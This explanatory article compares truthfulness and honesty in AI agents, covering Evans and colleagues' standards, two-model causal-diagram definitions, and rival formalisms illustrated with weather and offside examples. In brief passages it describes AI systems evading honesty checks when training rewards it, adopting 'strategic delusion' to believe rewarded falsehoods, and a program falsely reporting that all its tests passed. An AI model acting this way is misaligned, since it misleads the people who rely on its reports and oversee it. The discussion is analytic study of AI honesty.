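# Truthfulness and honesty in AI agents: formal definitions and when they coincide

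## What is the difference between answering truthfully and answering honestly?

An answer is truthful if it is correct about the world, and honest if it states what the answerer thinks is most likely. People often use the two words interchangeably, but artificial intelligence (AI) researchers distinguish them because a wrong answer from an AI system can have two causes. The system may not have known the right answer, or it may have known it and said something else. Giving the system more knowledge fixes the first problem but may not help with the second.

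Suppose the sun was shining at a weather station at noon, and someone asks a system that reads the station's reports whether it was. The system believes either that the sun was shining or that the sky was overcast, and it can give either answer, so there are four cases.

| | It believes the sun was shining | It believes the sky was overcast |
|---|---|---|
| It answers "sunny" | honest and true | dishonest, true by accident |
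| It answers "overcast" | dishonest and false | honest and false |

The row alone determines whether the answer is true, but its honesty depends on both the row and the column. Someone who later finds out what the sky looked like can therefore tell which answers were true, but not which were honest.

The least familiar case is an answer that is true by accident. The system believes the sky was overcast but answers "sunny", and the sky was in fact sunny. For humans, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. By that definition a true statement can be a lie, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists whether lies must be false among the questions under debate.

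Honesty in the sense used here is a simpler notion than not lying, because nothing in it turns on intention. Imagine a system that has picked up both a popular misconception and the correct account from its training text, gives the correct account the higher probability, and repeats the misconception anyway. Its answer is dishonest whether or not it aims to mislead anyone. (Whether AI systems have beliefs at all is contentious. For present purposes a belief is a matter of the probability that the system itself assigns to a claim, its *credence*.)

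### Truth as a public standard

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew the distinction in a form that later researchers took over. They wanted to know what rules society should set for AI systems that make statements to people, and they defined three properties, each a condition on every statement S:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
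- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. But a truthful system is not necessarily honest. Evans and colleagues write that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed" to be honest. The "almost" is needed because their formulas alone permit a system that states only truths and believes none of them. Every statement such a system made would have to be true by accident, which is extremely unlikely over many statements but possible for a single answer.

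A system that has no beliefs and never says anything meets all three conditions, so Evans and colleagues add that developers must also aim for informative answers. They deliberately define truthfulness narrowly enough that a true statement chosen to mislead does not violate it, because a standard that also covered misleading truths would be too vague to apply.

They would prefer to base public standards on truthfulness, mainly because an outsider can check it by comparing a statement with the world. Checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, which is very hard to find out for an arbitrary system. A developer who wanted a system free to lie could exploit this difficulty by building one that nobody can interpret. Training might even produce such a system without any bad intent from the developer, if systems that evade the honesty check earn more reward.

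A rule of honesty also leaves a loophole that Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". If a system is rewarded for false statements but penalized for dishonest ones, it can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehoods. A sales program that sincerely overrates its product does not break the rule. It may also be unclear whose belief counts. A company can appoint a spokesperson who believes what she says while her colleagues know it is false, and a complex network of AI systems could do the same without any identifiable part of it saying what it disbelieves.

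Evans and colleagues think that a fully honest AI may be possible, but that a system that makes many statements will almost certainly get some of them wrong. They therefore propose a rule weaker than truth, under which systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised this. Their proposal still includes honesty, for example through certificates for kinds of system whose honesty inspectors can establish.

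The argument that outsiders can verify truthfulness is strong when somebody can look up the answer. It weakens as questions get harder, because a checker who does not know whether the sun was shining cannot tell whether an answer about it is true. Evans and colleagues recognize this problem, so they frame their standard in terms of *suspected* falsehoods, which evaluators judge by likelihood. But the questions people most want to ask a very knowledgeable system are often ones they cannot settle themselves. For those questions, truthfulness largely loses the advantage of being verifiable, and the questioner needs an honest report of the system's best guess.

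Later work used the distinction to diagnose models' failures. In *Representation Engineering*, a paper on reading and steering the internal states of neural networks, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divided failures of truthfulness into capability failures, in which a model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, in which it does not faithfully convey what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) scored honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. They complain that developers often mistake tests of truthfulness for tests of honesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes much the same division, using "incompetence" for a false statement that the system assesses to be true. It calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell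 what a model takes to be true.

Writers still use these terms differently, however. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) finds no consensus on what honesty means for an AI model and traces one older usage that equates it with giving accurate information. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what one believes and what is factually accurate, which does not settle whether a sincere mistake is honest. Meaning Alignment's *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, where "truthful" means that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true. Evans and colleagues would call that honesty. Philosophers of lying similarly call a statement "untruthful" when the speaker believes it to be false.

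### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the informal distinction mathematically. The paper studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including its beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. Its running example is the system that answers questions about weather reports, which it models with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of cause and effect together with the probabilities that govern it. Each node is a variable, and the arrows never form a loop.

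| Node | What it stands for | Type | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | whether the sun was shining | chance | – |
| M₁, M₂, M₃ | the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed | chance | Y |
| Q | the question | chance | – |
| D | the answer | decision | M₁, M₂, M₃, Q |
| U | the score that the answer earns in training | utility | M₁, M₂, M₃, Q, D |

Chance nodes describe the environment, a decision node represents a choice made by the *agent* (here, the weather reporter), and a utility node represents the score the agent is trained to maximise. Each question is about the value of one variable. In the simplest version of the example, the questions are about measurements, and U is 1 if the answer states the measured value correctly and 0 otherwise.

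An arrow between chance nodes means that one variable influences another, as sunshine affects the temperature. An arrow from a node into D means that the agent knows that node's value when it answers. The nodes with arrows into D are the *parents* of D, and their values make up the agent's *observation*. Every other variable is *latent* for the agent at that decision. Sunshine is latent here because the station has no instrument for it, but it affects the measurements, so the agent can infer something about it from them.

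Some invented figures show how. Suppose that half of all noons are sunny, and that the thermometer gives a warm reading on 80 per cent of sunny noons and on 40 per cent of overcast ones. An agent that knows these figures, has only the thermometer to go on and sees a warm reading should have the following credence in sunshine:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

Its best guess is then "sunny". What it goes on to say is a separate matter, which depends on its *policy*: a rule that gives the agent's answer, or its probabilities of answering one way or another, for each observation. The diagram by itself contains probabilities for every node except D, and the policy supplies the missing ones. If the three measurements depend on one another only through the sunshine, the probability of any complete course of events is the product

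Pr(y) · Pr(m₁ | y) · Pr(m₂ | y) · Pr(m₃ | y) · Pr(q) · π(d | m₁, m₂, m₃, q) · Pr(u | m₁, m₂, m₃, q, d)

where small letters stand for the values of the variables and π is the policy. Two agents with the same beliefs, one honest and the other not, differ in the factor π and nowhere else.

Which variables are latent depends on the observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained latent for all of them until Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In diagram terms, the telescope added an arrow into Galle's decision node. Observers with the same data can still differ in how well they estimate latent variables. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams camera pictures and laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator and the AI receive the same data,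 but the operator cannot interpret the laser points, so the AI may have far better estimates of objects' size and distance, even though both variables are latent for both of them.

The weather reporter's developers see the same reports as the agent, so sunshine is latent for them too. They can reward an answer for matching a temperature they can read, but they cannot directly reward it for being right about sunshine. The diagram therefore has no arrow from Y to U.

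Because the arrows represent causes, the diagram also shows the effects of changing part of the environment. A *distributional shift* replaces the probabilities for one or more variables and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, temperature readings might follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, while reports from a hotter country follow one with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. The shift is more severe if the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather.

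In this last example, the agent learns of the fault, and someone checks its answers about wind against observations from a different station. An agent that kept reporting the gauge's reading would lose points on every windy day. A capable agent changes its policy and answers from how windy the place usually is, or from what the temperature and rainfall suggest. To capture this, Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a mapping that assigns a policy to every possible shift, rather than as a single policy. The jammed gauge thus tests whether the agent understands how its readings are produced, which a long run of correct answers under normal conditions would not reveal.

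### One model for the world and one for the agent

A single diagram cannot represent both truth and honesty. In the earlier example of the warm reading, the agent could mistakenly believe that the thermometer reads warm on 30 per cent of sunny noons and 60 per cent of overcast ones, while still thinking that half of all noons are sunny. After a warm reading, its credence in sunshine would be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or one third. The honest answer for this agent would be "overcast", although the true figures favour "sunny" by two to one. Someone who had only the true figures could not tell whether the answer was a lie or a mistake.

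Friedl and colleagues therefore use two models. The *objective model*, M*, describes the environment as it is, and the *subjective model*, M^A, describes it as the agent believes it to be. The two can differ in their probabilities, as in the thermometer example, or in their arrows. If an agent wrongly believed the thermometer was broken, for instance, its subjective model would have no arrow from Y to M₁. Truthfulness depends only on the objective model, but honesty also depends on the subjective model, because the agent's best guess comes from it.

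This makes honesty attainable in a way that truthfulness is not. Friedl and colleagues go further than Evans and colleagues and hold that honesty is *always* attainable, even for an agent with little information and a poor model, since the agent only has to report the best guess that its own model implies. This claim rests partly on their assumption that every agent makes optimal use of its model. A real system might contain all the information needed to work out a credence and still miscalculate. Its answer would then differ from the best guess that its model implies, but it is not obvious that the answer would be dishonest.

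Two simplifying assumptions tie M* and M^A together:

1. Both models contain the same variables.
2. The agent is never wrong about what it observes. The decision node D has the same parents in both models, and whenever one of them has a certain value, the agent believes that it has that value.

These assumptions ensure that the agent has a definite credence to report. That credence is the probability of Y given the observation, calculated in M^A, so Y must be in that model and the observation must reach the agent undistorted. The second assumption is weaker than it may seem, because it covers only the agent's knowledge of the gauge's reading, which is a separate variable from the wind. When the gauge jams, the agent knows that it shows "no wind" but may still be wrong about the wind. Even accurate knowledge of the observation may be too much to assume for a language model whose observation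 is a document of several hundred pages.

The first assumption matters more. An AI system might predict the weather very well using internal quantities that don't correspond to anything a meteorologist would recognise, including sunshine. Friedl and colleagues call this possibility *ontology mismatch*, a term from earlier work on the same problem. They set it aside and list it among their paper's limitations. They also assume that questions refer unambiguously to a variable in a language that developers and agent share. Without some agreement of this kind, it is hard to say what an honest answer would be, because an agent with no variable for sunshine has no best guess about sunshine to compare its answer with.

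Even with both assumptions, the agent's credence can be undefined. If its model M^A gives a reading zero probability and that reading then occurs, calculating the probability of sunshine given the reading requires dividing by zero. To avoid this, M^A must give positive probability to every reading that can actually occur.

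## How are truthful and honest answers defined formally?

Friedl and colleagues begin with a single answer and extend their definitions from there to policies and agents (Definitions 5 and 6 in their paper). Suppose that a question is about the variable Y and that the agent answers D = y, where y is one of the values Y can take. The answer is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if, for every value ŷ that Y can take,

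Pr^A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr^A(Y = ŷ | o)

Here o is the agent's observation, and Pr^A stands for probabilities in the subjective model M^A. Pr* will stand for probabilities in the objective model M*. In words, an honest answer names a value that the agent considers at least as likely as any other.

| | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | It equals the true value of Y. | No other value has a higher credence, given what the agent observes. |
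| Policy | Every answer it outputs is truthful. | Every answer it outputs is honest. |
| Agent | Its policy is truthful under every distributional shift. | Its policy is honest under every distributional shift. |

A single answer can be honest by luck, and judging whole policies and agents guards against this. Suppose a program tells its users whatever weather they hope for. If a user hopes for sunshine and the program also considers sunshine most likely, "sunny" is an honest answer, because the condition only compares the answer with the program's best guess. But the program's policy is honest only if it gives its best guess in response to every report, and the program is an honest agent only if it still does so when the climate changes or an instrument fails. For policies and agents, truthfulness and honesty are both all-or-nothing. One dishonest answer in ten thousand makes a policy dishonest,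 and the definitions don't measure how close it came to being honest.

Honesty under a shift makes sense only if the agent's credences take the shift into account, although the formula does not show this. If the credences still came from the pre-shift model, a weather reporter that knew its wind gauge had jammed would have to keep reporting "no wind" to count as honest.

### The definitions in terms of probability

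"Every answer it outputs" is imprecise when both the weather and the policy may involve chance. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues therefore restate the definitions for policies in terms of probabilities (Definitions 25 and 26). The restated versions concern one variable at a time, so a policy can be honest about temperature and dishonest about sunshine. A policy π is truthful about Y if, for every value y,

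Pr*_π(D ≠ y and Y = y | Q = "Y") = 0

The subscript means that the agent follows π, and Q = "Y" means that the question is about Y. For each value, the probability that Y has that value and the agent answers something else must be zero. Since Y has only one true value, these probabilities add up to the total probability of a false answer, so the condition is equivalent to Pr*_π(D ≠ Y | Q = "Y") = 0.

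For honesty, Friedl and colleagues first define a function f that picks out the best guess for each observation:

f(o) = arg max_ŷ Pr^A(Y = ŷ | o)

where "arg max" means the value ŷ at which the probability is highest. A policy π is honest about Y if, for every observation o and every value y,

Pr*_π(D ≠ y and f(o) = y | o, Q = "Y") = 0

In this formula, the best guess f(o) comes from the subjective model, while the outer probability comes from the objective model because it concerns what the agent actually answers. Given the observation, f(o) is fixed, so the only remaining randomness is in the policy. The condition therefore reduces to π(f(o) | o) = 1, which means the agent is certain to give its best guess.

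The agent in the earlier example misjudges its thermometer. Its credence in sunshine is one third after a warm reading and, by the same kind of calculation, about 64 per cent after a cold one. Its only honest policy is to answer "overcast" after every warm reading and "sunny" after every cold one, the reverse of the answers that the true probabilities support.

Friedl and colleagues assume discrete variables in their formal definitions, and the formulas work only for these. If temperature were continuous, each exact value would have probability zero. The probabilities in the truthfulness condition would then be zero whatever the agent said, so every policy would count as truthful. Every answer would also count as honest, because no exact temperature would be more probable than any other. The normally distributed temperatures in the paper's weather example therefore need rounding, say to whole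 degrees, before the definitions apply.

### Why an honest policy always exists and a truthful one may not

If Y has finitely many values, the agent has its highest credence in at least one of them. The agent can give the corresponding answer because Friedl and colleagues assume that D can take every value that a variable can. Choosing such an answer for each observation makes the policy honest, and doing so under every shift makes the agent honest.

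A truthful answer exists in each single case too, namely the true value. The difficulty is that the agent must choose its answer on the basis of its observation, and the same observation can occur with different true values. With the true figures for the thermometer, one third of warm readings come from overcast noons. An agent that answers "sunny" with probability p after a warm reading gives a false answer with probability

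p · (1/3) + (1 − p) · (2/3)

which is never less than one third. Over all noons, the best available policy is to answer "sunny" after a warm reading and "overcast" after a cold one. It fails on the 20 per cent of noons that are warm and overcast and the 10 per cent that are cold and sunny, so it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. A truthful policy would have to be wrong with probability zero, and in this environment there is none.

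Truthfulness is even harder to achieve for an agent than for a policy. Friedl and colleagues do not draw this consequence, but their definition implies that no agent can be truthful about a variable that is latent for it, provided the variable has at least two values. The definition covers every possible shift, including one that makes the sunshine depend on a fair coin toss and disconnects all the instruments from it. Any answer the agent gives about sunshine is then wrong half the time. An agent can be truthful only about variables it observes directly, so the interesting comparison between honesty and truthfulness is between policies in a given environment.

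### Ties and impossible observations

The two versions of the honesty definition treat ties differently. If the agent gives "sunny" and "overcast" a credence of one half each, both answers are honest under the version for single answers, which uses "≥". The restated version assumes that f picks out exactly one value for each observation, but does not specify which one when there is a tie. If a tie-breaking rule selects "sunny", then "overcast" becomes dishonest even though the agent considers it just as likely. When Friedl and colleagues explain the restated version in words, they require only that the answer be *a* most likely value, which fits the first version. A simple fix is to let f(o) be the set of all the most likely values and require that the agent's answer belong to it with probability 1.

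Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) take the same permissive view of ties in *Good Guesses*, a philosophical theory of how people answer questions under uncertainty. They think someone may guess heads before the toss of a fair coin, although tails is equally likely. A drawback of this view is that an agent evenly divided on whether a piece of code contains a bug can always say there is no bug and still count as honest, but the same answer becomes dishonest if its credence in a bug rises to 0.501.

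The restated definition covers every observation the agent could in principle receive, including those with probability zero in the objective model, but the probability of an answer *given* such an observation is undefined. One solution is to ignore these observations, as Friedl and colleagues do in their theorem about when honesty and truthfulness coincide. Another is to look up the answer in the policy, which specifies one even for observations that never occur. If an agent would lie only in response to a report it can never receive, its policy is honest under the first solution and dishonest under the second. If a shift makes that report possible and the policy stays the same, the agent is dishonest under both.

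### Four ways to read a question

Friedl and colleagues point out that "What is the value of Y?" is ambiguous for an agent that considers more than one value possible. They list four readings, each needing a different definition of honesty. Suppose the temperature is 10, 20 or 30 °C and the agent's credences in these values are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

| Reading of "What is the temperature?" | Honest answer |
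|---|---|
| Is there a value that you believe is the temperature? | No, if believing something takes a credence above one half |
| What is your credence in each value? | 0.40 for 10 °C, 0.35 for 20 °C and 0.25 for 30 °C |
| What is your expected value? | 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 30 = 18.5 °C |
| What is your best guess? | 10 °C |

The expected value is an average weighted by credence, and in this case it is a temperature that the agent is sure is wrong. It is also defined only for variables whose values can be averaged, unlike "sunny" and "overcast".

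Friedl and colleagues adopt the last reading. They consider plain assertions conceptually clearer to study than reports of credences, and more relevant to language models, which mostly make statements such as "The sun is shining!" rather than list probabilities. Scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting their credences accurately, belong to the second reading. Their definition ignores how wrong an answer might be. By the agent's own credences, the answer "10" misses the true temperature by 8.5 degrees on average, and the answer "20" by 6.5. The answer "20" might be more useful to someone deciding how much to heat a greenhouse, but it would be dishonest under this definition.

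The agent also considers its honest answer more likely to be false than true, since its credence in 10 °C is only 0.40. This may conflict with Friedl and colleagues' informal account of honesty, "saying what one believes to be true", depending on what it takes to believe something. According to the Lockean thesis, people should believe whatever they have a high enough credence in. If the threshold is one half or more, the agent does not believe that it is 10 °C. But Holguín argues in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* that to think something is, roughly, to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, and that this can be rational at an arbitrarily low credence. On his view, the agent does think that it is 10 °C, so it is saying what it thinks.

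Holguín's view is part of a wider debate about whether belief in the ordinary sense is weak. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre hold that believing something means finding it more likely than the salient alternatives. *Strong belief is ordinary* accepts that their result is important but argues that common sense also includes a more demanding notion of belief. If both notions are in ordinary use, a person who hears "It is 10 degrees" may reasonably take the agent to be fairly sure. The agent in the example is not fairly sure, but its answer is still honest under the definition.

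People can avoid this problem by giving a less specific answer. Dorst and Mandelkern describe someone guessing which law school a student will choose, when the chances are 38 per cent for Yale, 30 for Harvard, 20 for Stanford and 12 for NYU. Both "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are reasonable guesses, but "Yale or Stanford" is not, because it leaves out Harvard while including a less likely school. They explain this pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which people may weigh differently. By the same rule, "10 or 20 degrees" would be a reasonable guess about the temperature, since the agent gives it a credence of 0.75. Friedl and colleagues' agent cannot give that answer or say "I don't know", because each of its possible answers names a single value.

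### How the best guess depends on dividing up the outcomes

Under the best-guess reading, an agent's honest answers to two questions can also contradict each other. Suppose sun and rain exclude each other, and an agent gives sunshine a credence of 0.4, light rain 0.3 and heavy rain 0.3. If someone asks what the weather is, its honest answer is "sun", the most likely of the three. If someone asks whether it is raining, its honest answer is "yes", because its total credence in rain is 0.6. In the formal model, the questions point to two different variables, one with three values and one with two, and the agent gives the most likely value of each.

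Dorst and Mandelkern's law school case has the same structure. "Yale" is a good guess about where Latif will go, but "no" is the better guess about whether he will go to Yale, because its probability is 62 per cent. They represent a question as a division of the possibilities into answers that do not overlap, and treat guessing as a relation between a person, a question and an answer. On their approach, a person's best guess about Latif always depends on the question.

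One reply is that an honest answer reports the agent's best guess about the question asked, and the credences behind the two weather answers are consistent. Forcing the answers to agree would also make them less accurate. If the agent denied that it was raining in order to match its first answer, it would expect to be right 40 per cent of the time instead of 60. A listener who knows the rule can also infer from the two answers that the agent's credence in sun is at least one third, since "sun" was the most likely of three possibilities, and at most one half, since "rain" was the better answer to the other question.

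*A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) disputes that this kind of reply is enough. It treats rational inquiry as requiring both that such answers be consistent with each other and that a best guess be the most likely answer. These requirements conflict, and the article argues that a familiar form of contextualism, on which the context determines what counts as someone's guess, does not resolve this. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define sincere communication as telling someone a statement that one believes, and their logic does not allow anyone to hold contradictory beliefs. An agent that knows that sun and rain exclude each other therefore cannot sincerely give both weather answers, "It is sunny" and "It is raining".

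The reply shows that the definition is consistent. But it also means that people cannot safely combine an honest agent's answers, even if they ask only yes-or-no questions. If they ask the weather agent separately whether there is sunshine, light rain or heavy rain, it will honestly answer "no" each time, although the agent is certain that one of the three is true. This problem does not arise when one of the most specific outcomes has a credence above one half. Any broader answer that includes this outcome then also has a credence above one half, so the best guesses about all broader questions agree with it.

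The definition also gives whoever divides up the outcomes considerable influence over which answer counts as honest. If the possible answers are "sun" and "rain", the honest answer is "rain", but splitting rain into light and heavy changes it to "sun" even though the agent's beliefs stay the same. Merging 20 and 30 °C into "20 or above" likewise changes the honest answer about temperature. The variable fixes the division in the formal model, but a conversational question like "What's the weather like?" leaves it open, and an agent might choose whichever division yields the most convenient answer. Context limits this freedom to some extent. Dorst and Mandelkern note that someone who has just guessed "Yale" will naturally say "yes" to "So, do you think he'll go to Yale?", and they suggest that the first question is still under discussion. A definition for use outside the model would have to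 specify when that happens.

### Rival definitions

Other formal definitions differ mainly in what they use instead of the agent's credences. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the two-model approach. It gives the speaker and the environment each a "belief base", a list of the basic facts that hold for them. An utterance is honest if its content holds according to the speaker's base and true if it holds according to the environment's.

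Icard and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, must tell his interrogators where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is at the cemetery. If Pablo says "Madrid", they call his answer an "objective lie", which is dishonest and false. If he says "the cemetery", he tells an "erroneous lie", which is dishonest but true, and it leads the interrogators to Ramon. If he names the family's house, he tells an "erroneous truth", which is honest but false.

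A belief base cannot represent degrees of confidence. Any claim it does not support counts as false, so Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a claim nor its negation. If Pablo had no idea where Ramon was, naming any place would count as dishonest, but under Friedl and colleagues' definition, he could honestly name whichever place he considered most likely. Sakama and colleagues' logic can represent a speaker who has no belief either way. They count a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, so a claim that the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves is neither sincere nor a lie.

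Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, approach honesty as software engineers and define an "honesty bug", a defect that developers can test for and repair. For a task x, an output y and the system's inner judgments j,

HB(x, y, j) = 1 if F(x) = 1 and, for some claim p, S(j_p, p) ≠ S(y, p); otherwise HB(x, y, j) = 0

F(x) is 1 if the task requires faithful communication. S is 1 for affirming the claim and 0 for denying it, and j_p is the system's judgment about p when it makes its final claim. A program that judges that one of its tests failed and then reports that all of them passed has an honesty bug. A program has no honesty bug if it cites a non-existent source that it judges to be real, or if it changes its judgment before reporting. A program that plays a werewolf in the party game Werewolf and claims to be a villager has no honesty bug either, because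 the game permits the claim and F(x) is therefore 0. Friedl and colleagues' definition has no such exemption, so the same claim would be dishonest if made in answer to a question.

The formula covers only claims that the system explicitly affirms or denies and on which it has a definite judgment. Xiao and colleagues deliberately leave out implied claims, omissions and differences in confidence. Uncertain answers are hard to classify because the formula sets no threshold for a definite judgment. In the earlier example, the agent's credence in 10 °C is 0.40. If that is too weak to count as a definite judgment, the agent can say "10", "20" or "30" without an honesty bug, although only "10" is honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition. If a credence of 0.60 *against* 10 °C counts as a definite judgment that it is not 10 °C, saying "10" is an honesty bug even though it is the agent's best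 guess.

A third approach infers what an agent believes from how it acts. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, summarise a 2023 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues that takes this approach. According to their summary, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. If the agent would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour does not reveal what it believes. An agent deceives another about a false claim if it intentionally influences the other's decision, the other believes the claim, and the first agent does not. An agent brings about an outcome intentionally if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over an alternative.

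This is a definition of deception rather than honesty. A carefully chosen true statement can be deceptive if it leads a listener to a false belief, but it may still be an honest answer to the question asked. Pablo's answer "the cemetery" is dishonest, but it does not deceive his interrogators about Ramon's whereabouts, because the belief they form is true. Friedl and colleagues' definition does not refer to a listener.

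If belief is defined by behaviour, researchers can test for it by changing what the agent observes and watching how it responds, without examining its internal workings. But an agent's behaviour depends on the stakes as well as on its credences. A greenhouse controller might close the roof whenever its credence in rain exceeds 0.1, because rain would ruin the seedlings. At a credence of 0.2 it closes the roof, as it would if it had observed rain, and it would leave the roof open if it had observed dry weather. By the behavioural criterion it believes that it is raining, although its best guess is that it is dry. The answer "It is dry" is then honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense but contradicts the belief inferred from its behaviour.

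## How can an honest agent be wrong?

An honest agent gives a false answer whenever its best guess is false. Its guess can be false because it observes too little to settle the question, or because its subjective model leads it to the wrong conclusion from what it observes. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both causes with a football referee who must decide whether a player was offside (illegally far forward when a teammate played the ball) (Example 5 in their paper). The referee relies on his linesmen, who watch from the edge of the pitch and raise a flag for offside. In the diagram, Y is whether the player was offside, X is the linesmen's report and D is the referee's call. Arrows run from Y to X and from X to D, so Y is latent for the referee.

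### Too little information

The first referee knows that his linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. They wrongly flag an onside player, and he rules offside. Friedl and colleagues call him honest but not truthful.

Whether his call really was honest depends on something the example leaves open, namely how often players in such situations are offside. Suppose the figure is 20 per cent, and the linesmen are equally accurate about offside and onside players. After a flag, the referee's credence in offside should be

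(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.198 / 0.206 ≈ 0.96

If the flag stays down, his credence that the player is onside is above 0.99. His best guess always matches the linesmen's report, so the honest policy is to follow it, and he is wrong in the 1 per cent of cases where they are wrong.

Now suppose that only 0.5 per cent of players are offside. In 100,000 decisions, the linesmen correctly flag 495 of the 500 offside players, but they also flag 995 of the 99,500 onside ones. Only about a third of the flags are correct, so the referee's best guess is "onside" with or without a flag. An honest referee therefore never rules offside. He looks negligent, but he makes half as many mistakes as a referee who follows every flag.

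| Policy | Wrong calls if 20% are offside | Wrong calls if 0.5% are offside |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the linesmen | 1% | 1% |
| Always rule "onside" | 20% | 0.5% |
| Always rule "offside" | 80% | 99.5% |
| Contradict the linesmen | 99% | 99% |

Friedl and colleagues' description therefore fits only if at least 1 per cent of players are offside. Below that figure, a referee who repeats a flag gives an answer he should think is probably wrong.

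These four policies are the only ones that don't involve chance, because the referee's call can depend only on the flag. Choosing among them at random gives an error rate between theirs, so nobody in the first referee's position could do better than the lowest figure in the column. A referee with more to observe could do better. With three linesmen who err independently, and 20 per cent of players offside, a referee who followed the majority would be wrong only about three times in 10,000.

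### A wrong model

The second referee has perfect linesmen, but he believes they have taken bribes and report whatever helps the team they want to win. His subjective model has no arrow from Y to X, so their reports don't change his credence that a player is offside. A player scores from an onside position and the linesmen correctly report this, but the referee rules him offside. The call is honest because the referee thinks the player was more likely offside than onside, but it is false even though he had all the information he needed.

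A referee who ignores his linesmen can only go by how common he thinks offside is. If he thinks 20 per cent of players are offside, his honest call is always "onside". So for him to rule the scorer offside honestly, the story must also assume that he gave offside a credence of at least one half before hearing any report. If he thinks most players are offside when only 20 per cent are, he will call every player offside and be wrong about 80 per cent of them.

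A milder suspicion might do no harm at all. Suppose the referee knows that 20 per cent of players are offside and has a credence of q that his linesmen are corrupt, in which case he expects them to flag half of all players at random. Otherwise he expects them to be perfect. After a flag, his best guess is "offside" as long as

0.2 × (1 − q/2) > 0.8 × q/2

which holds when q is below 0.4. Without a flag, his best guess is "onside" at any q. A referee who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of bribery is wrong about his linesmen but makes every call correctly. An error in the model produces a false answer only if it changes which value comes out as most likely.

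More linesmen would help the first referee, who already knows exactly how reliable his are. They would be useless to the second, who would assume that they were corrupt too, but he would stop making mistakes if he learned that his current linesmen were reliable. A bonus for correct calls would give neither referee a reason to change, since each already gives the answer he considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues attribute the first referee's error to a lack of information and the second's to a lack of capability. Their theorem about when honest and truthful answers coincide has one condition to rule out each problem.

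This division depends on what counts as information. In the formal model, information is only what the agent observes when it answers, and everything it learned earlier is part of M^A. If the second referee had read a convincing but false newspaper report about the bribes, he may have reasoned well from his evidence, but his mistake would still count as a lack of capability in the formal model. Similarly, a fact missing from the document a language model is given is missing information, while the same fact missing from its training data is a defect in its subjective model.

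A third source of error is miscalculation, which Friedl and colleagues exclude by assuming that agents make optimal use of their models. A referee might know that 0.5 per cent of players are offside and that his linesmen are 99 per cent accurate, wrongly conclude that a flag makes offside 99 per cent likely, and sincerely rule offside. On his own figures, onside is about twice as likely. Read literally, the definition makes his call dishonest, although most people would call it an honest mistake.

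### True by accident

A false belief can also make a dishonest answer true. Suppose the second referee is mistakenly sure that the scorer was offside, but lets the goal stand because the home crowd frightens him. His call is correct, but it is dishonest because he doesn't believe it.

When a question has only two possible answers, the opposite of a false best guess is always true. A dishonest policy can then be far more accurate than an honest one. If 20 per cent of players are offside, a referee who believes that every player is offside but always says the opposite will be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if he said what he believed. A dishonest agent is less likely to be right by accident when there are more possible answers. An agent that believes the temperature is 10 °C but says it is 20 °C is still wrong if the actual temperature is 30 °C.

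If this dishonest referee came to trust his perfect linesmen but kept saying the opposite of what he believed, his better knowledge would make all his calls wrong. Developers who judged a similar AI system only by its answers could improve its model of the world, see its accuracy collapse, and blame the improvement instead of the dishonesty.

Philosophers disagree about whether a statement like the frightened referee's is a lie. John Turri holds that lies must be false. In his example, a politician lies about Iraq having weapons of mass destruction. If we hear that the audience believed this lie, we can apparently conclude at once that the audience was mistaken. Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, replies that "lie" can refer either to what someone says or to the act of saying it. The audience believes a lie in the first sense, which may be why it has to be false. The act may require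 only that the speaker disbelieves what he says. On this reading, the frightened referee lied even though what he said was true.

### Should a careless agent count as honest?

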